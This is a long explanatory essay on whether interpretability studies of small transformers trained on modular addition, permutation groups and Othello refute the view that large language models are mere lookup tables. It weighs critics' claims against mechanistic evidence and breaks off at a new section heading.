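# Do findings on small arithmetic networks refute the view that large language models are lookup tables?

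## What the lookup-table view claims, and the argument against it

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. In this way it writes essays, answers questions and produces working code. Its makers train it on an enormous body of text, including large parts of the web, rather than writing rules of grammar or arithmetic into it. People disagree about what it ends up doing with that text.

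Some critics hold that a large language model does little more than store its training text and reproduce it. On this view, the model is a lookup table, a store of input-output pairs that answers by finding the input and returning the output stored with it. A printed multiplication table works this way, so one that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. An algorithm is a procedure of fixed steps that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind, including new ones. For example, someone who knows long multiplication can work out 13 × 12 without having seen the problem before.

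One reply to the critics relies on experiments with very small networks. Researchers trained them on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. They found that the networks first memorised their examples and later learned a general algorithm. On this argument, if a tiny network can learn an algorithm, the critics must be wrong about large ones. Whether this follows depends on what the critics claim, and their claims differ.

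### What the critics wrote

In *Nonsense on Stilts*, written in June 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the suggestion that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, might be sentient. He called it "a spreadsheet for words" and wrote that all such models do is "match patterns, draw from massive statistical databases of human language". Spreadsheets and databases store data, so this wording comes close to describing a lookup table. But his complaint is that LaMDA relates words only to other words, like foreign Scrabble players who score points with English words they do not understand. A system with that defect could still run a good algorithm, as a pocket calculator does.

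The view of the linguist Emily Bender, who is associated with the phrase "stochastic parrot", is harder to classify. Lecture slides by Bender describe a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms from its vast training data". In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) distinguishes two readings of this idea. It may mean only that models combine words according to how words occur together in text, which is true but describes the task, whatever the method. Or it may mean that models draw at random from a table of combinations found in their training data, which is a claim about the method. Bender seems mainly interested in meaning. Slides from a later lecture, Bender (2024), define form as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning as the relation between language and something outside it. An algorithm that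 correctly manipulates digits involves only form, so finding one inside a model would not affect Bender's claim about meaning. However, Yetman also quotes a 2020 passage about method, in which Bender and Koller write that, to respond coherently to unfamiliar inputs, a model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a model has only memorised pairs to work with, so evidence of an algorithm bears on it directly.

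In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared ChatGPT to a compressed image, which keeps the gist of the original and discards the detail. When asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT fills in text between two known points, much as image software fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours. Chiang denies that this is simple memorisation. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, got nearly all two-digit sums right, and few web pages contain a sum like "245 + 821". But its accuracy fell to ten per cent on five-digit numbers, and its mistakes suggested to Chiang that it did not carry the 1.

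The same essay also contains a good reason to expect language models to become more than lookup tables. Chiang observes that the most effective way to compress a file of a million worked sums is probably to derive the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which can reproduce every sum in the file and work out any other. Chiang thought GPT-3 had not derived those principles, but the comparison with compression doesn't rule out a later model doing so.

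François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that language models are a "big interpolative memory". Inference Magazine's *The Parrot is Dead* quotes a longer passage from the interview, in which the memory turns out to hold a "bank of solution programs". Given a puzzle, the model fetches a suitable program and applies it: "All it's doing is program fetching." An earlier remark by Chollet, on the weblog of the programmer Simon Willison, describes this store as continuous, so it is no list of separate entries either. What Chollet denied was that models could put together a new program on the spot for a problem of an unfamiliar kind. An addition algorithm inside a language model would therefore be no embarrassment to Chollet. It would be one more program in the bank. (Chollet's own test for the missing ability, a set of visual puzzles called ARC,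 is a different matter: Inference Magazine reports that the best score rose from 35 per cent at the time of the interview to 87.5 per cent with OpenAI's o3, for reasons it calls unclear.)

### How a transformer works and learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, which multiply the numbers by the model's parameters, or weights, and add the results. Training sets the weights, of which there are billions or trillions, and they stay fixed afterwards. Anything the model keeps from training, whether a table or an algorithm, must be in the weights.

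Language models of this kind are transformers, and each layer of a transformer consists of attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At the word "it", for example, attention can bring in information from the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and outputs a value that depends on the sum, for instance zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The probability of token *i* is then exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ᵢ is its logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

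Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in text from the training data, compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Researchers test the model on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. Correct answers on these examples count as generalisation, and a plain lookup table could get them right only by luck. Many training runs also apply weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours solutions with small weights. Storing thousands of separate answers tends to take more total weight than storing one rule that produces them all, so the penalty can push a network away from memorising answers and towards learning the rule.

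### What "lookup table" can mean

In one sense, every language model can be called a lookup table. Without the randomness that chatbots add when they choose words, the same input always gives the same output. Inputs have a maximum length and are made from a finite set of tokens, so someone could in principle list every input with its output. For inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the list would have 50,000^1,000 rows, or about 10^4,699. A reader's comment under the Inference Magazine essay, "It's still a lookup table," rests on this point. Yetman grants that a table could reproduce any finite function that a system computes by cleverer means. But the same is true of an eight-digit pocket calculator, whose 10^16 addition problems could also be listed with their answers. In this sense, the label gives no information about how a language model works, and no experiment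 could count against it.

The literal version is a stronger claim: a language model stores its training examples and can only return those, so it should fail on anything new. Yetman finds a claim close to this in 2024 work by Dentella and colleagues, who write that models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns".

The blending version allows for some novelty, because it holds that a language model retrieves the stored examples most like the input and mixes them. Chiang's averaged pixels are an example, as is what other writers call approximate retrieval. Yetman illustrates the latter with a toy translator from English to French, which stores *chat* under the letter pairs in "cat" and *chaton* under those in "kitten". Given "kitty", which is not stored, it returns *chaton* because "kitty" shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman answers that the letter pairs are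 themselves a learned representation of the input, so approximate retrieval is not an alternative to the thesis that models use representations. This is a fair defence of Yetman's thesis, but it does not show that the toy translator has an algorithm for translating, and it plainly does not have one.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) takes a related position, that models extrapolate from their training data in a direction the prompt sets. Its evidence against parroting is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12, though 11 usually follows "8 + 3 =". This is evidence against a table that looks up only the last few characters. It is weaker evidence against prediction of the likeliest next token, which is how the paper describes the parrot view, because 12 is the likeliest next token after the whole prompt,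 and the example leaves open how the model arrives at it.

According to the narrow-rules version, a language model stores many small rules, each valid for a limited range of inputs, rather than examples or a general procedure. Yetman describes a case that McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 in the language model BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and BERT relied on the shortcut of answering yes if all the words of the second sentence occurred in the first. The shortcut did well on the usual test sets but failed on a set where such overlap didn't mean that the second sentence followed.

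Researchers call many such rules a "bag of heuristics" when their small contributions combine to produce an answer. Such a system could answer 36 + 38 correctly without adding the two numbers. One rule favours answers that end in 4, because the inputs end in 6 and 8. Another favours answers between 60 and 80, and a third favours answers above 70 when both inputs exceed 35. Only 74 fits all three rules.

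"Table or algorithm?" can be a bad question, because an algorithm can consist largely of lookups, as it does in school arithmetic. Children memorize a table of 100 sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and learn to add longer numbers by working from right to left and carrying. To add 478 and 256, they look up 8 + 6 = 14, write 4 and carry 1. They then look up 7 + 5 = 12, add the 1, write 3 and carry 1. Finally, they look up 4 + 2 = 6, add the 1 and write 7, which gives 734. The same 100 entries work for numbers of any length, whereas a table covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries and still couldn't add four-digit numbers. Finding a table inside a model therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm, and researchers still have to check what the rest of the model does with the entries.

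Column addition without carrying, but with the leftmost column's sum written out in full, gives 624 for 478 + 256. With random digits, this procedure gets about 55 per cent of two-digit sums right and about 9 per cent of five-digit ones. The five-digit figure is close to the ten per cent that Chiang reports for GPT-3, but the two-digit figure is far below GPT-3's almost perfect score. One explanation would be that GPT-3 had memorised the two-digit sums, since there are only 8,100 pairs. This is a guess from two figures, but memorised answers alongside a faulty procedure are the sort of mixture one should expect, and a single label for the whole model would not describe it.

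### The argument from small networks

Erich Grunewald's 2023 post *Against LLM Reductionism* puts the case against the critics in its best-developed form. Grunewald accepts that language models match patterns, and that they are in a sense massive lookup tables. The objection is to the word "just", which suggests that the models can do nothing except memorise by rote and must fail on new kinds of input. Set out in steps, the core of the argument is this:

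1. Small networks have learned fully general algorithms for addition. A small transformer did so for modular addition, after a long period in which it had only fitted its training examples, and a network of 422 parameters did so for binary addition.
2. Large language models share the transformer architecture, so they too can learn general algorithms.
3. Language models show phase transitions, which are rapid changes in what a network can do over a short stretch of training or of model size. These are hard to explain if the models only memorise.
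4. So rote memorisation cannot be the whole of what language models do.

Grunewald also cites evidence from behaviour. A Google language model with extra training on technical text solved about half of a set of hard mathematics problems. Its developers searched the training text for the 100 problems on which it did best and found none of them. Changing the wording or the numbers did not lower its score. Grunewald admits that nobody had examined that model's internals and found an algorithm.

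The post makes a larger concession in a footnote. The small transformer was trained only on addition, while addition makes up a tiny fraction of a language model's training data. In the language model, the rules of addition also compete for space in the weights with other general rules and memorised fragments. Grunewald sees no reason why a language model could not learn such rules in the same way, only more slowly. That may be right, but the experiments on small networks did not test it.

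The first two premises show only that a transformer can hold a general algorithm, which would be true even if no language model had ever contained one. The small transformer first memorised its examples, with the same architecture and the same number of parameters. If sharing an architecture is a reason to expect algorithms in language models, it is equally a reason to expect tables. Whether a network forms a table or an algorithm must depend on something else, such as the data, the length of training or the weight decay, and a language model may differ on all of these from a network that sees only sums.

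The step from "can" to "does" therefore depends on the third premise, which Grunewald also acknowledges is weak. Some tasks allow no partial success, so steady growth in ability looks like a sudden jump when it reaches the level the task requires. Even if the argument succeeds, it contradicts only the claim that language models are literally lookup tables and nothing more. A model could do more than memorise by rote, by blending stored examples or combining the votes of thousands of narrow rules, without containing anything like the small network's addition algorithm.

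An Inference Magazine essay goes further and describes how a parrot would work internally. The model would search its training data for the most similar pattern and copy it. Researchers who looked inside models found circuits, subsets of a network's components that carry out particular tasks. Early finds included attention heads that detect a repeated pattern in the input and continue it, even when the pattern never occurred in training. Later work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, traced how a model writes a rhyming couplet. After the model ended the first line with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the second line, which would end on one of those words. According to the essay, this proves that the model "isn't just a giant lookup".

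One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that language models *only* look things up, and the couplet is a fair candidate. But the essay's inference goes wrong because it assumes that "circuit" means "general algorithm". Components that carry out a task may do it by a narrow rule or by lookup. BERT's word-matching shortcut presumably ran on some set of components too. To tell which method a circuit uses, researchers have to find out what it computes and over what range of inputs it works. The essay itself describes a mixed picture, in which a model first memorises a table, then switches to a circuit where it has seen enough examples. In some domains, it says, the model saw too few examples and never switched.

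### Why behaviour alone may not settle it

A machine described in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* shows the limits of using new problems to test whether a model is a lookup table. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. A large team goes through them and records on tape every one in which one party's replies make sense. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The questioner types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can reply sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the questioner types.

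Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than any fact about its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The dispute about language models requires only the weaker point that, if a table is complete, someone reading its answers may be unable to tell that they come from a table.

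No real model has a complete table. Block considers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 possible strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his point is about the concept of intelligence. Whether language models are lookup tables is a factual question, though, so size matters. A model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers to store everything in, so any table inside it will lack entries for some new inputs.

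So behaviour can count against the literal version. Yetman describes a test by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent when the pairings were random. They then rotated the whole scheme, so that every code went with a wrong name but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36 per cent, although web pages are unlikely to contain those pairs. Retrieving stored pairs, or even blending them, should have produced the ordinary names, which were wrong in this test. The model still missed nearly two thirds of the answers, which is hard to square with an exact procedure, although some were marked wrong only because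 the wording differed, as with "wine" for "dark red".

Behaviour is weaker evidence for deciding among the remaining possibilities. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect the children from school by a route she has never taken. Her arrival home with them doesn't show whether she used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in town. Block anticipated a similar problem when he suggested that a hybrid of a fairly small table and a set of conversational tricks might match an ordinary, easily bored human talker. Language models are also hard to test in practice because, as Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point out, their training data is vast and often secret, so outsiders can seldom be sure that a problem is new to the model.

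This is why Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, want researchers to go beyond testing what models can do and examine the mechanisms behind it. Reading information out of a network is a start, but the network may not use that information. In their example, a good enough instrument might recover a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond, though the pond makes no use of the word. To learn what a network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation they remove or blank part of the network and see what stops working. In activation patching they copy internal values from one run into another and see which of them determine the output. Both methods are laborious on a model with billions of parameters but far easier on a network that only adds, where the right answer is always known and there are few enough parts to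 examine them all.

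## How a small network adds on a circle

The best-known network of the kind Grunewald cites is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Given two numbers from 0 to 112, it has to output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more. For 70 and 60, the right answer is 17, since 130 − 113 = 17. The researchers then studied the trained weights until they could write a formula for how the network gets its answers.

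The input consists of three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. The network turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, and processes the embeddings with four attention heads working in parallel and an MLP of 512 neurons. At the equals sign, it outputs 113 logits, one for each possible answer. Nothing in the input shows that 70 is larger than 69 or that the two are neighbours, so at the start of training the 113 number tokens are arbitrary symbols.

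There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, with strong weight decay, and kept the remaining 8,940 or so for testing. A table of the training pairs would get about one in 113 of the test pairs right by luck. The trained network gets nearly all of them right, though it did so only long after it had fitted the training pairs.

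### Addition as rotation

On a clock face with 113 marks instead of 12, every number has an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Sums wrap around automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. The network does this on five circles at once. Each step from one number to the next covers *k*/113 of a turn, where *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, depending on the circle. Nanda and colleagues call these values of *k* the key frequencies. If *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 is the size of one step in radians, the procedure is as follows.

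1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*) for each key frequency, and does the same for *b*. A cosine and a sine together fix a point on a circle, and researchers call this way of representing a number a Fourier feature.
2. Attention and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They use the school identities cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*).
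3. The output weights compare the result with each candidate answer *c*, by computing cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*))cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*))sin(*w*ₖ*c*).
4. The same weights add up the five cosines, and the total is the logit of *c*. A cosine is never more than 1 and equals 1 when its angle is zero, so the total is highest when *c* is the right answer.

The comparison with candidates is easy for a network, because cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) are fixed numbers that the weights can hold. Combining the angles is harder, because it requires multiplying a value that depends on *a* by a value that depends on *b*, and most of a transformer multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Attention can multiply two such values, because how strongly the equals sign attends to each number depends on the numbers themselves, and that strength multiplies whatever attention brings over from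 them. According to Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads form products in this way, each at a single frequency, while the other two mostly make the circle values larger. The neurons compute the remaining products.

### Working through 70 + 60

We start with frequency 14. Since 14 × 70 = 980, which is eight full turns of 113 with 76 left over, the number 70 lies 76/113 of the way round the circle, at 242.1°. The number 60 lies 49/113 of the way round, at 156.1°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, or 38.2° after subtracting a full turn, which is where 17 lies. The network gets the same result using cosines and sines instead of degrees: (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°.

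For the candidate 17, the difference *a* + *b* − *c* is a whole number of turns on every circle, so all five cosines are 1. If the five circles have equal weight, the total is 5. The neighbouring answer, 18, has a much lower total, and the next-highest totals are for 1 and 33, each 16 steps from 17.

| Frequency | *c* = 17 | *c* = 18 | *c* = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
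| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.340 |
| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.000 | −1.967 | 2.590 |

One circle would be enough in principle, because only the right answer scores exactly 1, but the margin over some wrong answers would be tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of the 113 in a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. Nanda and colleagues give this as the reason the network uses several frequencies. The real network weights them unequally, with frequencies 42 and 52 counting for nearly 50% more than the others.

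### The evidence for this account

People who look for waves in a network can easily find them, so Nanda and colleagues checked the account in four ways. They began with the embeddings, where only six of 56 possible frequencies have a noticeable size. The later parts of the network use just five of those six. The attention strengths and neuron activity also rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change.

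Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduce the weights from the neurons to the logits with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of the weights' overall size. These weights could have held 113 unrelated patterns, one for each answer. The logits fit the formula too. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of two inputs and a candidate answer.

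The individual neurons were a third check. For 433 of the 512, a formula that uses the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in their activity. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 with the values from the formulas, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. (Loss is the measure that training reduces, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. This network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so *p* was typically about 0.9999998.)

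The fourth check, ablation, gave the strongest evidence. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the key frequencies improved it by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers, which follow no wave pattern, to be spread thinly over all the frequencies. If so, the network performed better after losing most of any training pairs it still stored.

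They also trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same procedure with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler network without attention and traces its frequencies to the random starting weights.

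### How general the algorithm is

The network gives right answers for pairs that were not in its training data, but it could not do the same for numbers that were not in the data, so whether its procedure is general depends on the kind of input. Each number occurs in about 68 of the training pairs, and training on those pairs moves it to its place on the five circles. If the researchers had left out every pair containing 70, nothing would have moved 70 to its place, and weight decay would have shrunk its starting values towards zero. The number 113 has no token. Column addition works for numbers of any length, whereas this network would need further training to handle a single extra number or a modulus of 114.

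There are also only 12,769 possible problems, few enough to print as a table. As with the pocket calculator, the case that the network uses an algorithm has to rest on how it works.

The network also contains a table. Its embedding is a list with 113 rows that gives each number's position on the circles, and the network learned those positions one by one. Nanda and colleagues describe one ingredient of the attention strengths as "just a lookup table" on the input token. But the list holds positions of single numbers, not sums. It has ten values for each number, or 1,130 in total, while the full addition table has 12,769 answers. The network then applies the same steps to every pair of numbers. School arithmetic also combines a small memorized table with a general procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly contrasts independent entries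 with shared wave features, which can represent the whole addition table. It adds that a network need not carry out the formula literally.

So the literal version of the lookup-table view is false for this network, which returns answers it never stored. The blending version also does badly, because blending requires stored examples to mix, and the procedure doesn't search for pairs that resemble the input. The narrow-rules version is harder to dismiss, because five circles that each contribute to a total look a little like five rules whose outputs are combined. But according to Nanda and colleagues, each circle favours the right answer for every pair. Other researchers found networks in which this isn't true.

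### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the procedure described above its name, the Clock. They trained many small networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

A Pizza network starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°. The answer, 4, lies at 120°, twice that angle. Other pairs that add up to 4, such as 0 and 4 or 6 and 10, have midpoints on the same line through the centre. So each answer has its own line, with a thin slice of pizza on either side of the centre, and the network has to work out which slice the midpoint is in. It can do this without multiplication by doubling the angle with absolute values alone, since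 |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Neurons that output zero for negative sums produce absolute values easily.

The score for a candidate *c* is then |cos(*w*ₖ(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The factor is zero when the numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, so the network cannot use the circle to tell whether the answer is 8 or 10. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the pairs right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. A network with ordinary attention, which they classed as a Clock, got every pair right with three circles.

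Each circle in a Pizza network therefore works for some pairs and fails for others, but the network as a whole succeeds because different circles fail on different pairs. This partly resembles the narrow-rules version, although a handful of rules that share one formula is very different from thousands of unrelated rules. The whole procedure still counts as an algorithm because it gives the right answer for every pair.

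Zhong and colleagues used the pattern of the logits to tell the two methods apart, because both kinds of network added with perfect accuracy. In the network they classed as a Pizza, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance when they kept one circle at a time, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. They also built networks in which they could vary the strength of attention. Stronger attention favoured the Clock over the Pizza, and the changeover came at a higher attention strength in wider networks.

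Many of their networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34.31 per cent had number embeddings that formed circles, and among networks with two to four layers, 6 to 12 per cent did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test for circles, so some networks that failed it may have had nearly circular embeddings, but they left the other methods for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and lists the study by Zhong and colleagues among its seven examples. It is safer to say that circles are common and that researchers understand the networks with circles best.

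Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the division into two methods in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a Clock and a Pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at each group as a whole, just before the neurons apply their cut-off at zero. In both networks the values lay on a flat disc, as the Pizza method predicts, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. The Clock network also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which was supposed to distinguish a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

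*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. A single frequency gives something like one remainder. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, answers that are 8 apart look almost alike at frequency 14, because 113/14 is a little over 8. This frequency therefore narrows the answer to roughly every eighth number. The other frequencies narrow it differently, and only one number fits them all.

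Most of the account by Nanda and colleagues probably survives this. The dispute is about the second of the four steps, in which the network combines the two positions. Their evidence for the embeddings and the output weights doesn't depend on how that step works. Their formula, which has no factor for the distance between the inputs, also explained 95 per cent of the variance in their network's logits, well above the 75 per cent it explained for the Pizza network. (The comparison is loose, since the 75 per cent comes from single circles.) Still, although the network had passed four kinds of check, there was room for argument about its central operation.

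### The dispute over rearrangements

A similar argument arose over a harder task. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same result as some single rearrangement. The network is given two rearrangements and has to output that single one, and there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs. Mathematicians call a system of this kind a group. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, but a simpler one, because the order of the two inputs doesn't matter.

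Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one method for all tasks that combine two elements of a group. The method uses a mathematical representation of the group, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The candidate's score is the trace of this product (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal), which is largest for the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*ₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the circle algorithm is a special case of this method.

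Chughtai and colleagues found evidence similar to that for the circle. Two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and deleting the remaining 15 per cent did not change the loss. The embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, which matches the total number of entries in the matrices of those two representations. They call these embeddings "a memorized lookup table", which again holds single elements rather than pairs.

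Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from single numbers that record whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps. They argue that the neurons test simple facts about the answer. One neuron, for example, never fires when the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to place 5. It often fires when object 1 goes elsewhere, and other neurons cover the cases it misses. There are 25 combinations of object and place, which together identify the answer. Such neurons pick out sets of rearrangements that mathematicians call cosets.

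Stander and colleagues checked this by intervening in 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of the values from one input should stop the two inputs' values from cancelling when they ought to, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Replacing each neuron's cut-off with an absolute value should make the network's test cleaner, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³. They point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

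These predictions are impressive, but the coset account also seems to have been incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the patterns reported by both teams were real, but that neither explanation fully described how the neurons work together. They proposed a combined account and tested it on the reasoning that researchers who understand a network should be able to prove a minimum accuracy from its weights faster than by trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. For 45 of these, the combined account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, in about a third of the time that trying every pair would take. For roughly half it guaranteed nothing, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. Their proofs based on the coset account guaranteed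 nothing for any network.

Wu and colleagues also ran the interventions designed by Stander's team on a network that could not have worked the way the coset account describes, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Such interventions can expose a wrong explanation, but an explanation that passes them has less support than it appears to. This also applies to the frequency ablations on the circle network. They are good evidence that the network relies on the key frequencies, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation of how it uses them.

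In all the rival explanations, though, the network breaks each input into reusable parts and combines them in the same way for every pair, rather than looking up the answer in a table of 14,400 entries.

### A network that follows a board game

Mathematicians knew compact solutions for addition and rearrangement long before anyone trained a network on them. The board game Othello is messier. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a straight line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only on game transcripts, written as lists of squares, to predict legal but not necessarily good next moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

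It learned to do so with high accuracy. Memory alone could not explain this, because there are far too many possible games for the network to store. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists about 23.8 million games in the larger of two training sets, a negligible fraction of the games possible in sixty moves.

The researchers then tested whether the network kept track of the board. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to read the state of each square from the network's internal values, and it succeeded. That first probe had to be fairly flexible, but Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a simple weighted sum of those values was enough. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network records whose disc is on a square as "mine" or "yours" rather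 than as black or white.

The network might have held a readable record of the board without using it, like the word in Millière and Buckner's pond. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) changed this internal record, and the network then offered almost exclusively moves that were legal on the altered board, so it does use the record.

For many readers, the internal board found in networks trained on Othello was the best available evidence against the lookup-table view. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* contrasts learning the rules and dynamics of a system with "merely memorizing patterns". But a network could also use memorized patterns to produce an internal board, and the probes and edits do not show how the network arrives at it.

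In July 2024, jylin04 published an interim report on that question, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. The network seems to work out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One rule might be that if a player has just played A4 and already holds C4, then B4 is now theirs. A person would apply one rule for flipping discs anywhere on the board. The report does not rule out that the network also contains such a general rule, but jylin04's best guess is that it has only the many small ones.

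A comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that this may be close to the best that the network's design allows. That seems plausible, because the network has eight layers and so cannot update the board sixty times in sequence, as a person replaying the game could. It has to work out much of the board in parallel, and local rules suit that well.

If the best guess is right, the Othello network refutes the literal version of the lookup-table view but supports the narrow-rules version. It also shows why finding a faithful internal model of a task is not the same as finding an algorithm for it.

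Grunewald's first premise nevertheless holds up, at least for modular addition. Gradient descent, the procedure of small corrections that trains all these networks, can produce an algorithm in a transformer without anyone supplying the method, and one well-understood network is enough to prove this. The disputes about clocks and pizzas don't affect the premise, because they are about *which* algorithm the network has. But finding the algorithm took a great deal of work by hand, even in such a small network. The research group Google PAIR warns in the introduction to its guide to modular addition that it isn't yet clear how to apply such techniques to the largest language models.

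## What the jump in accuracy shows in small training runs

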